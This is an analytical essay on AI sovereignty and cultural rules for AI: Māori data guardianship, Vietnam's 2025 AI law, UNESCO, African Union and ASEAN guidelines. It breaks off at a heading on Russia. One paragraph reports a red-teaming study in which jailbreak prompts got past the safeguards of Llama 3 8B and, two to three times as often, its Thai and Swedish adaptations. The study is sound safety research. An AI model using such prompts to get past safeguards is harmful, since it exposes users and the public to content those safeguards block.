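The survival of languages is the reason for AI sovereignty that people outside government find easiest to accept. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, notes that commercial models may struggle with regional dialects. It adds that young people in some countries are adopting global norms, and that governments may see a culturally aligned model as a way to keep traditions alive in schools. No one knows whether a chatbot can do this, and young people who ignore traditional stories from their families may ignore them from a chatbot too.

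Access to services is a more practical reason. Lee notes that cultural misunderstanding can affect who gets useful information and whose qualifications an AI system undervalues. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues that depending on outside developers may limit a country's ability to meet its own linguistic and social needs. It describes two Japanese models trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens, and reports that they perform comparably to strong open models on Japanese tests.

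Self-respect is another motive for AI sovereignty. Tanner and colleagues observe that some countries want recognition as producers of AI, not only as consumers. This is a real political motive but a poor guide to spending, because a country can satisfy it with a national model that hardly anyone uses.

Finally, governments want to resist foreign influence, though they disagree about whose. A director at AI Singapore complained that Western models have a "West Coast American bias", while Taiwan developed its TAIDE model partly as a counterweight to Chinese models. The African Union warns in its strategy, as quoted by Ray, that outside AI may undermine "national sovereignty, Pan-Africanism values and civil liberties". Haslett and colleagues' results give some support to the complaint about American values, even for models from China.

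### Cost, dependence and scrutiny

Sceptics reply that much of this money will be wasted. Tanner and colleagues warn that domestic systems may perform worse than foreign ones and go unused. This objection is strongest against training a model from scratch. Adding a language or a set of principles to an open model costs far less, so a government whose goal is cultural has less reason to build everything itself.

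*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the "sovereign" products of five large American companies and found that these often rearrange a customer's dependence instead of ending it. NVIDIA, whose chief executive did much to popularise the idea of sovereign AI, reportedly earns about $30 billion from it, or 14 percent of its revenue. The company has led or supported AI data centres in 25 countries and promotes its Nemotron models as a way to reflect local languages and cultures.

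The risk differs by layer. A country that has downloaded an open model can keep using it whatever NVIDIA decides, but it still needs chips to run it. A country that rents access to a closed model can lose it overnight, however well the model fits its culture. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance based on a June 2026 workshop, reports that the US government's decision to block access to Anthropic's Fable model made other countries worry about an American "kill switch".

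The most serious objection is that sovereignty can shield a government from criticism. Stanford HAI notes that earlier debates about internet sovereignty gave authoritarian governments language for justifying censorship and surveillance. Appeals to culture are particularly useful here, because a government can dismiss its critics as outsiders who do not understand local values. Tanner and colleagues list filtering algorithms and political control of infrastructure among the dangers.

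National pride can also distract developers from safety. Chae and colleagues tried 750 prompts designed to get past each model's safeguards. The prompts succeeded 15.6 percent of the time against Llama 3 8B, and two to three times as often against its Thai and Swedish adaptations. The adaptations had apparently lost some of the original's resistance to harmful requests, and a buyer would not learn this by testing a model's knowledge of Thai history.

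### Māori claims to their own data

Ray describes sovereignty as a principle for organising states, "not individuals or communities". Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, make a claim that does not fit this definition. They want authority over their language and knowledge within a state that others largely govern, and they object to that state's institutions as well as to foreign companies.

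In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the technologist Amber Craig compares today's data and AI systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, the old European legal idea used to justify taking Indigenous land. Craig treats information as a living *taonga*, or treasure, that has its own ancestry and sacred restrictions and that people look after but do not own. This differs from ordinary data protection, which gives rights to individuals, because one person's consent cannot settle what happens to a story that belongs to a whole tribe.

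The claim also has a basis in law and politics. Dayle Takitimu, interviewed in *Māori Rights Must Shape AI Future, Says Dayle Takitimu* (Tukaki, 2026), wants human rights and Te Tiriti o Waitangi to shape New Zealand's use of AI. Te Tiriti is the Māori text of the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, in which the Crown promised the chiefs authority over their taonga. Whether taonga includes a set of voice recordings is open to interpretation, but the word is broad, and Māori have long applied it to their language.

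Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put these ideas into practice. It belongs collectively to five *iwi*, or tribes, according to RNZ, the country's public radio broadcaster. To build speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language, it asked the public to read sentences aloud. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and provided over 300 hours of labelled speech. They contributed under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which commits Te Hiku to using the data only for the benefit of Māori. A similar licence for its transcription service leaves guardianship of any recording with whoever submitted it.

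Only 4.3 percent of New Zealanders speak te reo fluently, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), so there are few speakers to record. Even so, Te Hiku's software reaches 92 percent accuracy in te reo and 82 percent in speech that mixes it with English. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024), citing *Time* magazine, reports that the software outperformed similar attempts by large international technology companies.

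Te Hiku is almost the reverse of Lee's Canadian assistant. It has strong control over the cultural material but relies on others for much of the rest, including NVIDIA for software tools and the New Zealand government for money. In 2019 the government agreed to fund Te Hiku's language platform for seven years. *Teaching the machines to speak* describes the platform's wider aim of letting other small Indigenous communities build their own tools. With such funding, a state can support a people's claim without taking over the data, although the people then depend on the state's budget.

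ChatGPT already writes te reo Māori fluently, in the standardised form that schools teach and national television uses. That might satisfy a government that only wanted AI to speak the country's languages, but it might not satisfy a tribe with its own dialect. The tribe might also object to a company selling its language back to it.

*Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* describes how a researcher named Keegan decided not to release a Māori voice model publicly, and is discussing with three iwi how they could become its guardians instead of the university. Guardianship has a drawback, since many of the roughly 30 percent of New Zealanders who know more than a few words of te reo might learn faster with a good synthetic voice. But once the model is public, anyone can make the voice say anything, and the iwi would have no practical way to take the model back.

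## How a soft norm differs from a binding one

People gave the broadcaster Te Hiku their recordings under a licence, so they could probably sue if it sold the data to an advertising company. The African Union's AI strategy also calls for data in indigenous languages, but a speaker of one of those languages could not sue anybody for leaving it out. Rules about AI and culture can't always be sorted into binding and voluntary ones, because a single law may contain both a duty that nobody has defined and a standard that most companies are free to ignore.

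### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, distinguish hard from soft law along three dimensions. Obligation is whether a rule is legally binding. Precision is how clearly it defines what is required. Delegation is whether a third party, such as a court or an agency, is empowered to interpret and enforce it. A fully "hard" rule is high on all three, and relaxing any of them makes it softer.

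In Abbott and Snidal's notation, a hard rule is [O, P, D], meaning that obligation, precision and delegation are all high. A small letter stands for a moderate level and a dash for a low one, so [O, –, –] is a rule that binds people but is vague and has nobody to enforce it. Abbott and Snidal also count a vague rule as hard if a court or regulator can make it precise later, which matters for laws that a parliament writes in outline and ministries fill in by decree.

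OpenAI's policy on localized versions of ChatGPT would be roughly [–, P, –]. It is fairly precise about omissions, but it creates no legal duty and only OpenAI interprets it. Many national constitutions contain a clause that is close to the reverse. It obliges the state to protect the nation's culture, and judges may be able to apply it, but it gives ministers little guidance on what to do.

Abbott and Snidal wrote about agreements between states, which often have no court to enforce them. Inside a country, courts and inspectors already exist, so the question of delegation narrows to whether some body has the job of interpreting a particular clause and the power to punish a breach of it.

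In practice, binding rules are often imprecise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, in places without a leading AI developer of their own. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. The definitions were mostly in guidance and strategies, "where precision carries the least consequence". Delegation was also weak, as almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on what they found. These rules concern safety, but there is little reason to expect rules about culture to be more precise, because a large model is easier to define than a custom.

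### Can a rule be partly binding?

Many legal scholars object to the idea that law can be softer or harder. In their view, a rule either creates a legal duty or it does not, and a judge cannot find a company partly liable because the rule it broke was only partly law. Some also worry that the term "soft law" gives guidelines an authority that no legislature has voted for, and makes real duties look negotiable.

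A legal obligation either exists or doesn't, at least for a given person and a given act. Officials may encourage a company to label a video, for example, but their encouragement doesn't create a legal duty to do so. This is a good reason to keep the terms "soft norm" and "binding law" separate.

The objection is much weaker against the other two dimensions. A company can write software to meet a legal duty to label AI-generated videos, but it can only guess at what a legal duty to respect tradition requires. A judge who cannot work out what a clause requires may also decide the case on other grounds, which leaves the clause with little practical effect. Even obligation can vary within one document, because the same text may bind a ministry and only encourage a company, as Vietnam's ethics framework for AI does.

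### A duty to comply with cultural values

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025/QH15, on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It covers Vietnamese and foreign organisations and individuals that take part in AI activities in the country, from research to everyday use. In the government news portal's English reference translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026), Article 4(3) requires these activities "to comply with ethical standards and cultural values of Viet Nam".

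The requirement appears in a list of fundamental principles, together with human oversight and energy efficiency. Its word "comply" expresses a duty, while the principle on energy efficiency uses only the words "encourage" and "promote". But principles at the front of a statute often guide how officials and judges read the rest of it, and it is uncertain whether anyone could break this one on its own.

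The bigger problem is imprecision. Article 3 defines eight terms, including "provider" and "serious incident", but not culture, values or ethics. Article 4 doesn't require the government to issue more detailed rules, as many later articles do for their subjects. China's rules on AI output at least name some of the values they require.

Suppose a young woman in Hanoi asks a chatbot whether to move in with her boyfriend before the wedding. Her grandmother and her colleagues, all Vietnamese, might give her opposite answers. If the chatbot tells her to go ahead, an official could argue that the developer, the company that sells the chatbot or even the woman herself has failed to comply, since "AI activities" include development, provision and use. Someone could argue just as easily that all three have complied.

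The clause also doesn't specify whose values count. Vietnam officially recognises 54 ethnic groups, of which the Kinh are by far the largest, and "cultural values of Viet Nam" could mean the values of the Kinh, those that all 54 share, or those that official documents attribute to the nation. Article 4(3) also requires non-discrimination, so a model that treated Kinh wedding customs as the Vietnamese standard might violate that requirement while trying to respect cultural values.

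Leaving the term undefined is defensible, because customs change and a statute that listed them would soon need amending. Legislators also leave words such as "reasonable" undefined, and courts give them a meaning case by case. This works only if people can read the decisions. Article 28 requires authorities to publish inspection conclusions and administrative sanctions, so a body of decisions on cultural values could in principle build up.

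The law's own checks will not produce many such decisions. Before a high-risk system goes into service, a conformity assessment must show that it meets the requirements of Article 14. These cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, transparency and accountability, but do not mention culture. A hospital AI system could pass without anyone considering whether the way it breaks bad news suits a Vietnamese family.

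### An ethics framework that binds only the public sector

Article 26 provides for a national ethics framework and lists its principles as safety, human rights and fairness, well-being, and innovation with social responsibility. Culture is not among them, but the Ministry of Science and Technology included it when it issued the framework as Circular 05 on 10 March 2026. According to VietNamNet's *National AI ethics framework issued to guide safe responsible rollout*, the design of AI systems "must follow social ethical norms and Vietnam's cultural identity" and avoid discriminatory output or harm to community interests.

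For most companies, the word "must" overstates the framework's legal force. Under Article 26, the state *encourages* organisations and individuals to apply it. Article 27 is stricter about government and public services, where the use of AI must ensure "a responsibility to comply" with the framework. The law firm Russin & Vecchi reads the circular the same way in a commentary published by Conventus Law, saying that it applies directly to state agencies and to anyone who develops, supplies or uses AI for public administration or public services, and is optional for everyone else.

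So the same sentence about cultural identity can be binding or voluntary depending on who buys the product. If a company sells one chatbot to a private bank and to a provincial tax office, it has to follow the framework for the tax office but not for the bank. It could avoid the duty by not selling to the state, so the framework works much like a condition of public contracts.

Enforcement relies heavily on the organisations themselves. Conventus Law describes a sample form for assessing their own adherence to principles such as safety, human rights and social well-being. They must also set up channels for complaints about bias, discrimination, harmful content or misuse. An agency that fills in such a form has little reason to rate its cultural fit poorly and no obvious way to measure it.

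Article 27 contains a stronger tool. Agencies must prepare an impact assessment for any high-risk system and any system that significantly affects human rights, social equality or the public interest. They must publish it, except for secrets and personal data. This requirement does not mention culture either, but an agency deploying a chatbot in a Hmong-speaking district could hardly assess social equality without considering language.

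This is a clear change from Vietnam's earlier approach. In June 2024 the same ministry issued a guide to responsible AI for researchers and developers. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam: Balancing AI benefits and risks* describes the guide as a voluntary standard. Within two years, the ministry had moved to a framework that binds the public sector and its suppliers.

### What the state has to provide

Articles 16 to 18 put duties on the state instead of on companies. Article 16 requires it to invest in, build and operate AI infrastructure as a public service, including large language models for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages. Under Article 17, the prime minister must issue a list of datasets for essential sectors, with priority for subjects that include culture, Vietnamese and minority languages. Article 18 also prioritizes research on such language models and on technology for processing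 Vietnamese knowledge. Under Article 25, small companies and research groups can also get vouchers to use the models.

These articles are more precise than Article 4(3), because anyone can check whether a public Hmong model exists. But they set no budget, deadline or list of languages. The state could build a good Vietnamese model and very poor ones for two minority languages, and say it had done its duty. The articles give Hmong speakers no procedure for challenging that decision, so delegation is low even though the obligation is real.

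Vietnam's Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, provides the first detailed guidance on the country's AI law, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) reports that the decree's 46 articles cover subjects including risk classes, labelling, national infrastructure, data and support vouchers. The decree gives companies guidance on labelling synthetic videos and gives the state rules for organising its data and infrastructure.

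Even an excellent Vietnamese model might give the woman in Hanoi the same advice an American model would. Articles 16 to 18 would then have achieved their purpose without helping anyone comply with Article 4(3).

### Is there a penalty for ignoring the cultural clause?

Article 29 is broad enough to cover the cultural clause, because it applies to anyone who violates the law and makes no exception for the principles in Article 4. Violators may face administrative sanctions or criminal prosecution, depending on the nature, severity and consequences of the violation, and must pay compensation if it causes damage.

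Article 29 contains no amounts and leaves the details of administrative sanctions to the government, so Conventus Law's description of this as a "clear penalty regime" seems too favourable. An inspector normally needs a rule that describes the offence and sets the fine, and no decree yet appears to do this for any part of the AI law, including Article 4(3). A prosecutor would need a matching offence in criminal law. Compensation is possible in theory, but a family would struggle to prove that a chatbot's opinion on marriage had caused it a loss.

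Other penalties for misusing AI focus on false content. In *Compared to the old regulations*, the journalist Hạo Thiên reports that Decree 174 of 2026 sharply raises fines for many online violations. Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026) describes a further Ministry of Public Security proposal on cybersecurity and personal data. Under rules like these, officials could punish a faked video of a religious ceremony for being false, without having to decide whether it offended Vietnamese values.

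It is also too early to learn much from the lack of a known case. Providers and deployers of systems that were already running on 1 March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. The authorities can suspend a system sooner if they decide it risks serious harm.

### What became of the ban on harming traditions

Raymond Sun's example of a binding cultural rule came from an earlier Vietnamese law, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025). Sun probably had Article 12(6) in mind, which in the English text prohibited using, providing or implementing AI systems to infringe on a long list of interests and rights "and to undermine fine customs and traditions". Sun fairly reads this as a ban on harmful AI systems, although the clause prohibited certain uses of AI rather than a certain kind of system.

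The clause no longer applies, though commentators disagree. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the earlier law's AI provisions continue to apply alongside the new law. Le and Do's *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law* states that the new law fully supersedes them. Article 33 of the AI law supports Le and Do's reading. It repeals the earlier law's definition of AI systems, its policy on AI, all of its Chapter IV, and Article 12(6), which it cites by number. The earlier provisions had taken effect on 1 January 2026, so the ban on undermining customs lasted two months.

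Something similar survives in Article 12(1) of the earlier law, which Article 33 leaves unchanged. Article 12(1) prohibits taking advantage of digital technology industry activities to "create negative effects on social ethics", among other harms. The earlier law probably still applies to chatbots, because they are software and it covers software in general. A lawyer might argue that AI now falls outside it altogether, because the definition that classed AI systems as digital technology products has been repealed.

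The AI law may also apply such bans indirectly, because Article 7 prohibits using AI to commit acts that other laws forbid. Using a chatbot to harm social ethics could therefore break both laws. The National Assembly may have dropped the separate ban on undermining customs because it considered this general rule sufficient, or because it did not want the AI law to contain a specific cultural offence. The text fits either explanation.

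The change made the cultural rule weaker in form but wider in scope. Article 12(6) was in a list of prohibited acts, and a model that merely lacked information about Vietnamese customs would not normally have broken it, because lacking information is not an attempt to undermine them. Article 4(3) is only a principle, but it requires compliance with cultural values, and the same model might well fail to comply.

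### How a vague clause can gain force

The table rates the main provisions on the three dimensions. For comparison, it also rates the duty to mark AI-generated content. The ratings are judgments, and a court decision or a new decree could change several of them.

| Provision of the AI law | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 4(3): comply with cultural values | Moderate to high, for everyone | Low | Moderate: inspectors, but no known fine |
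| Art. 11(2): mark AI-generated audio, images and video | High, for providers | High | High: detailed rules and inspections |
| Arts. 16–18: language models and data | High, for the state | Moderate | Low |
| Art. 26: ethics framework in the private sector | Low | Low on culture | Low |
| Art. 27: ethics framework in public services | High, for agencies and suppliers | Low on culture | Moderate |

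The cultural duty that applies to the most people is thus also among the least clear. Companies still have reason to take it seriously, because a vague rule gives considerable power to whoever applies it. The Shiv's *Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the law's politics, argues that concepts such as cultural values and public order often work as flexible tools that let the Vietnamese authorities intervene when technology seems to threaten social stability or official narratives.

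The AI law lets inspectors demand technical documents, system logs and training data. After a "serious incident", a term that includes significant harm to public order, the authorities can order a company to suspend or recall its system. An official who objected to a chatbot's account of a religious minority would not need a fine under Article 4(3) if the same answer could count as a threat to public order. A foreign company that wants to stay in the market might then make its model avoid such subjects, even though no published rule requires it.

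Technical rules could also make the clause more precise. Under Article 26, the ethics framework guides the drafting of technical standards and regulations. Tilleke & Gibbins note that such standards are not binding until legislation or a national technical regulation incorporates them. If the ministry wrote a test of cultural identity into such a regulation, conformity assessors might have to apply it to high-risk systems before those systems go into service. The prime minister's list of high-risk systems took effect on 15 August 2026 and covers six sectors, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026).

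Companies would then know what to build, but the ministry would have to choose a reference group, a set of questions and a pass mark, and defend each of them. The ministry can avoid those arguments as long as the clause stays vague. A less ambitious step would be to use the publication duty in Article 28 to explain, in the first few decisions, which answer broke the rule, whose values it offended and how the ministry knew.

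## Voluntary guidelines and national strategies

Vietnam wrote cultural values into a statute, but most governments that want AI to fit local culture have used strategies and guidelines instead. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed 135 countries for the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* and found that 47 had a law, strategy or guideline that addressed cultural and linguistic diversity in AI. In 52 countries, the government had started practical work in this area, such as multilingual datasets or a national language model.

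Most of the texts in those 47 countries promote diversity without assigning concrete tasks. Few countries require developers to train on diverse data or adapt their systems to local languages. Procedures for redress are also rare, so people whose culture a chatbot misrepresents usually have no dedicated way to complain. The table converts the Index's regional percentages into numbers of countries.

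| Region | Countries assessed | With a text on cultural and linguistic diversity | With a government initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 32 | 19 | 21 |
| Asia and Oceania | 30 | 11 | 16 |
| Africa | 39 | 6 | 7 |
| South and Central America | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| Middle East | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Caribbean | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Northern America | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Europe has the highest share, probably because it has many national languages that are small by world standards and governments that can afford to support them. Many of the complaints about foreign values in AI, however, come from Asia and Africa.

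### What the Index counts

Researchers in each country answered up to 382 questions about public evidence dated between 1 November 2023 and 30 September 2025, and a second team checked their answers. The Index recorded a case whenever a country had a government text covering one of 17 policy areas. Of the cases in the Global South, 78 percent were non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North.

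Counting cases gives broad laws a lot of weight. A law that covers ten areas counts ten times, and the EU's AI Act counts again in every member state assessed. That one law accounts for 51 of the 76 gains in binding coverage since the first edition of the Index in 2024. Counting each document once avoids this problem, and by that measure about 76 percent of recent AI frameworks were non-binding. Adams and colleagues report this share as both 164 of 215 and 150 of 197.

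None of these percentages is specific to culture. The Index accepted EU law as evidence of binding rules in ten areas, but not in cultural and linguistic diversity. Europe's 19 texts on the subject are therefore national, and the non-binding share among them is probably higher than the 42 percent for the Global North as a whole.

The Index also puts culture and language in one category. It counts a plan to build speech recognition for a minority language the same way as a rule about the moral advice a chatbot gives, so the figure of 47 cannot show how many governments care about values. Because the Index assesses governments and not AI systems, it also cannot show whether these policies have made any model fit its users better. Its data end before December 2025, when Vietnam passed its AI law.

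### UNESCO's recommendation

The most widely adopted text is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which UNESCO's member states approved in November 2021. It recommends that they apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", including by passing laws where necessary.

The chapter on culture has seven paragraphs. Under the first two, states "are encouraged to" use AI to preserve heritage and endangered languages, and to examine how translation software and voice assistants affect the nuances of human speech. One fear is that people will use a dialect less if software cannot process it. A Sicilian family might speak standard Italian to its voice assistant, for example, and the children might then hear less Sicilian at home. Under the other five paragraphs, states "should" take steps such as training artists to use AI and making local content easier to find through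 recommendation algorithms. "Should" is the stronger wording, but neither creates a legal duty.

This chapter contains little about the values in a model's answers. The most relevant passage is in the chapter on governance. Under it, states should take account of local custom and religion, but human rights are universal and take precedence. In the case of the landlord who wants a chatbot to turn away tenants of a certain faith, local custom therefore matters, but the tenants' rights come first.

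Another passage says that states should set up mechanisms to "require AI actors to disclose and combat any kind of stereotyping", which would impose duties on companies even though the text is voluntary. The Index suggests that few governments have imposed such duties concerning culture.

UNESCO also says that developers from countries with ethical standards for AI should keep to those standards when they sell abroad, while respecting the laws, standards and practices of the buyer's country. These two aims can conflict. For example, a developer's home standards might rule out gender stereotypes, while a foreign school wants a chatbot that steers girls towards nursing because local parents expect it. UNESCO's guidance on exports does not settle which aim should prevail unless human rights are at stake.

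Under UNESCO's recommendation, states "should" monitor their own policies, and no outside body can find them in breach. UNESCO offers methods for assessing how prepared a state is and what effects an AI system may have. States "may wish to consider" setting up an ethics commission or an observatory.

Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of the 193 member states were known to use AI for surveillance, although the Recommendation opposes mass surveillance. Adams and colleagues later found credible evidence that governments in 35 of the 135 countries they studied had used AI in ways the Index classes as an unacceptable risk, a category that includes mass biometric surveillance and police misuse of AI. The Recommendation didn't stop these governments, though it may have restrained others.

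### The African Union and ASEAN

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is more specific about values. The tenth of its fifteen action areas provides for ethical principles that respect, among other things, "African culture and values". Its example is Ubuntu, which it describes as respecting "collective community over individuality". A developer could apply this by having a model give more weight to the family's claims when it advises on personal dilemmas. In Jeripity Venkata's study of such dilemmas, AI models gave much more individualist advice than Nigerians' survey answers would suggest.

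The same item calls for the inclusion of women, but it does not explain what a model should advise when a family collectively decides that a daughter should leave school. It also treats the continent as one reference group, although the African Union has 55 member states and far more cultures.

The strategy "calls upon" member states to write national AI strategies, train specialists and support start-ups, but does not mention culture in any of these requests. The closest it comes is asking the African Union Commission to arrange research into the risks AI poses to African "value systems". Amani Abou-Zeid, the commissioner responsible for the strategy, said in an African Union press release that AI systems "should be able to reflect our diversity, languages, culture, history", which leaves open who has to make them do so.

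The Commission must also write a five-year implementation plan. The OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in its policy database, gives the period as 2025 to 2030. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expect the strategy to guide countries developing their own AI rules. However, a government that ignores it faces no penalty.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2024) wrote its *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* mainly for companies and other organisations. Adoption is "voluntary", and national authorities "are encouraged to refer to" the guide when they make policy. Fong (2024), a researcher in Singapore, describes it as a practical guide for organisations more than a policy playbook for governments. ASEAN could hardly have made the guide binding, since it has no power to pass laws, as LSE's *Southeast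 Asia artificial intelligence governance guide in formation* (2024) notes.

LSE considers the guide's most important feature to be its advice to take account of countries' cultural differences. Yet none of the guide's seven principles is about culture, though the introduction says that AI decisions should align with "national and corporate values, as well as broader ethical and social norms". These can easily conflict. For example, a bank may value quick, impersonal lending decisions in a region where people expect a lender to hear them out. The guide does not say whose values should take priority.

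ASEAN also wrote the guide for what it calls traditional AI, such as systems that screen job applications, and left generative AI for a later adaptation of the guide. The original text therefore barely covers chatbots, which raise most questions of cultural alignment.

### Four national texts

The UAE's 2024 AI charter and Saudi Arabia's 2023 AI ethics principles are voluntary guidelines that promote cultural fairness, according to techieray. The commentator says they encourage developers to support Arabic and to check models such as Jais, an Arabic model from the Emirates, for bias in line with local values. Outsiders could easily check only the support for Arabic. If the reported plan for an Emirati version of ChatGPT went ahead, it would probably affect people's conversations with AI more than the charter does.

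According to Adams and colleagues, Kenya's strategy for 2025 to 2030 has cultural preservation as a guiding principle. It includes plans for research on chatbots for several local languages and presents language models as a way to preserve the nation's heritage. These are tasks for the state and its researchers, so on this description, a foreign company could sell Kenyans a chatbot that doesn't work in Luo or Kikuyu without going against the strategy.

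New Zealand's February 2025 guidance on generative AI in the public service makes more specific demands. Adams and colleagues write that it "mandates" government agencies to assess the technology's effects on Māori, Pacific peoples and ethnic communities, to consult Māori tribes and to respect Māori authority over their data. But the document has "guidance" in its title, so agencies may be free to depart from it.

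Even so, this guidance is the most practical of the seven texts. It specifies which agencies have to act, which communities they have to consider and which technology it covers. A tribe, minister or journalist can ask a ministry whether it consulted anyone before introducing a chatbot. But the guidance applies only to the public service, not to the chatbots that most New Zealanders use at home.

### How a text without legal force takes effect

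Governments may follow a voluntary standard if others publish how well they comply. The Index, which draws on UNESCO's Recommendation, is an attempt at this. It scores each country out of 100, from 75 for Norway to 4 for South Sudan.

Culture counts for little in that score. Inclusion and diversity is one of five equally weighted dimensions. Government policy makes up 60 percent of each dimension, and cultural and linguistic diversity is one of three policy areas in this one. Its share of the total, before a penalty for misuse of AI by the government, is

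1/5 × 0.60 × 1/3 = 0.04

A government can therefore raise its score by at most four points through its policies on culture and language. In the Global South, the average number of areas covered by government texts rose from 2.5 to 4.7 between the two editions, but Adams and colleagues do not attribute the increase to the ranking.

The ASEAN guide is the clearest case of imitation. Its drafters consulted UNESCO's Recommendation and the EU's ethics guidelines, and cited Singapore's framework for AI governance. The guide's four main components, from internal governance to communication with stakeholders, are the same as those of Singapore's framework. Singapore's framework thus became a model for a region of more than 600 million people, though no one was obliged to adopt it.

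Governments can copy general principles such as transparency and fairness from one another because these fit many countries. Copying works badly for rules about culture, since a rule about Vietnamese family dynamics, for example, would be no use to the Philippines. If a region copies its ethics guidelines from elsewhere, they may be vaguest about its own culture.

The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) acknowledges technical and financial support from UNESCO. UNESCO could therefore promote its own voluntary standard by helping to pay for the African Union's strategy. Experts also move between such projects. Rachel Adams, the Index's first author, is listed as a contributor to the African Union's final strategy. None of this shows that UNESCO's money changed the wording on culture, and Ubuntu does not appear in UNESCO's own text.

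Governments can also fund what they recommend. Singapore funded its regional language models, and the German government backs the AI Language Proficiency Monitor, which aims to track how well leading models handle up to 200 languages. Publishing the results may embarrass developers whose models do badly in a language, even if no law requires them to improve those models.

UNESCO expects that norms "can mature into best practices, laws and regulations". Vietnam moved from a voluntary guide in 2024 to an ethics framework that binds its public sector in 2026. The link to law is more direct in the EU, where Recital 27 of the AI Act cites the EU's voluntary ethics guidelines of 2019 and says that AI should promote cultural diversity, among other aims. A recital explains a law's purpose and can influence how judges read it, but it creates no duty by itself, so the principle on culture did not become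 enforceable.

A government can also give a voluntary text some force by referring to existing laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of voluntary AI ethics frameworks in SEA* (2025) describes an Indonesian circular on AI ethics that is technically non-binding but has a directive tone and refers to obligations under existing law. A company that ignores the circular may break one of those laws.

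### Flexible or weak?

In the National Law Review, lawyers from Squire Patton Boggs argue that voluntary guidance suits a region as varied as South-East Asia and "strikes a healthy balance" between managing risks and encouraging innovation, especially where digital markets are young. LawTech.Asia adds that each state still has to adapt ASEAN's advice to its own legal, economic and cultural context.

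The case for flexibility is stronger for culture than for most subjects. Officials can withdraw a bad guideline on wedding customs, while a bad law may lead a company to block its AI system from discussing the subject at all. Officials can also use a guideline to ask developers to consult several communities, without first deciding which of them represents the nation.

The weakness of this approach is that it obliges no one to act. In *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, the US-ASEAN Business Council expects the guide's effect to depend on how closely member states refer to it in their own strategies. Across all subjects, Adams and colleagues found evidence of government implementation in only 55 percent of cases, and in 45 percent of those in the Global South. The most common activities were training courses and workshops. Adams and colleagues also warn that naming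 a marginalised group in a policy can create the impression that the government has dealt with the group's problem.

Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation and wrote one of the Index's forewords, sees reliance on voluntary guidelines as a sign of dependence. He argues that countries in the Global South have the imagination and legal skill to write binding rules but lack bargaining power, because "they must regulate technologies they depend on and cannot yet replace". If Kenya made fluency in Luo a condition of sale, for example, a large developer might leave the market, and Kenyans would lose a useful product.

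Some governments have passed binding rules anyway. Peru has a broad AI regulation, and Uruguay has given digital platform workers a right to written explanations of automated decisions that affect their working conditions. These examples weaken the claim that dependence leaves a state no choice, though neither rule requires a foreign developer to rebuild its model for a small market.

The EU imposed binding duties on AI companies but left cultural diversity in a non-binding recital. Lack of bargaining power cannot easily explain this, because AI companies do not want to lose the EU market. Difficulty in defining culture may be part of the reason, and the EU treaties also limit its power to harmonise national laws on culture. Vietnam relies heavily on foreign technology and still passed a binding clause, but the clause is too vague to impose any definite duty on foreign suppliers.

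The need for flexibility is a good reason to keep guidelines on values voluntary, but it does little to justify treating languages the same way. Kenya could require companies to publish how well their chatbots understand Swahili, Kikuyu and Luo without having to define Kenyan culture. Few countries have any such requirement, even though officials could check compliance with an ordinary test. The obstacles are probably the cost of testing, a shortage of staff to do it and the fear of losing a supplier.

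## Rules tied to funding, procurement and legal status

A government that fears losing a supplier can still go further than a guideline by setting a conditional rule. Nobody has to meet such a rule, but funding, contracts or a legal status depend on doing so. With organic food labels, for example, a farmer may use any permitted pesticide but then cannot sell the tomatoes as organic. Vietnam's ethics framework works the same way for companies that can choose whether to sell to the state.

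A company that fails to meet such a condition is not fined but does not receive the benefit. Officials must decide on each application, however, so they need a test and someone to run it. Vietnam could leave its general duty to comply with cultural values undefined, but Russia made conformity with national values a condition of state support. Within three weeks of the law's signing, Russian officials and companies were discussing how to test models on morality.

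### The models Russia's law covers

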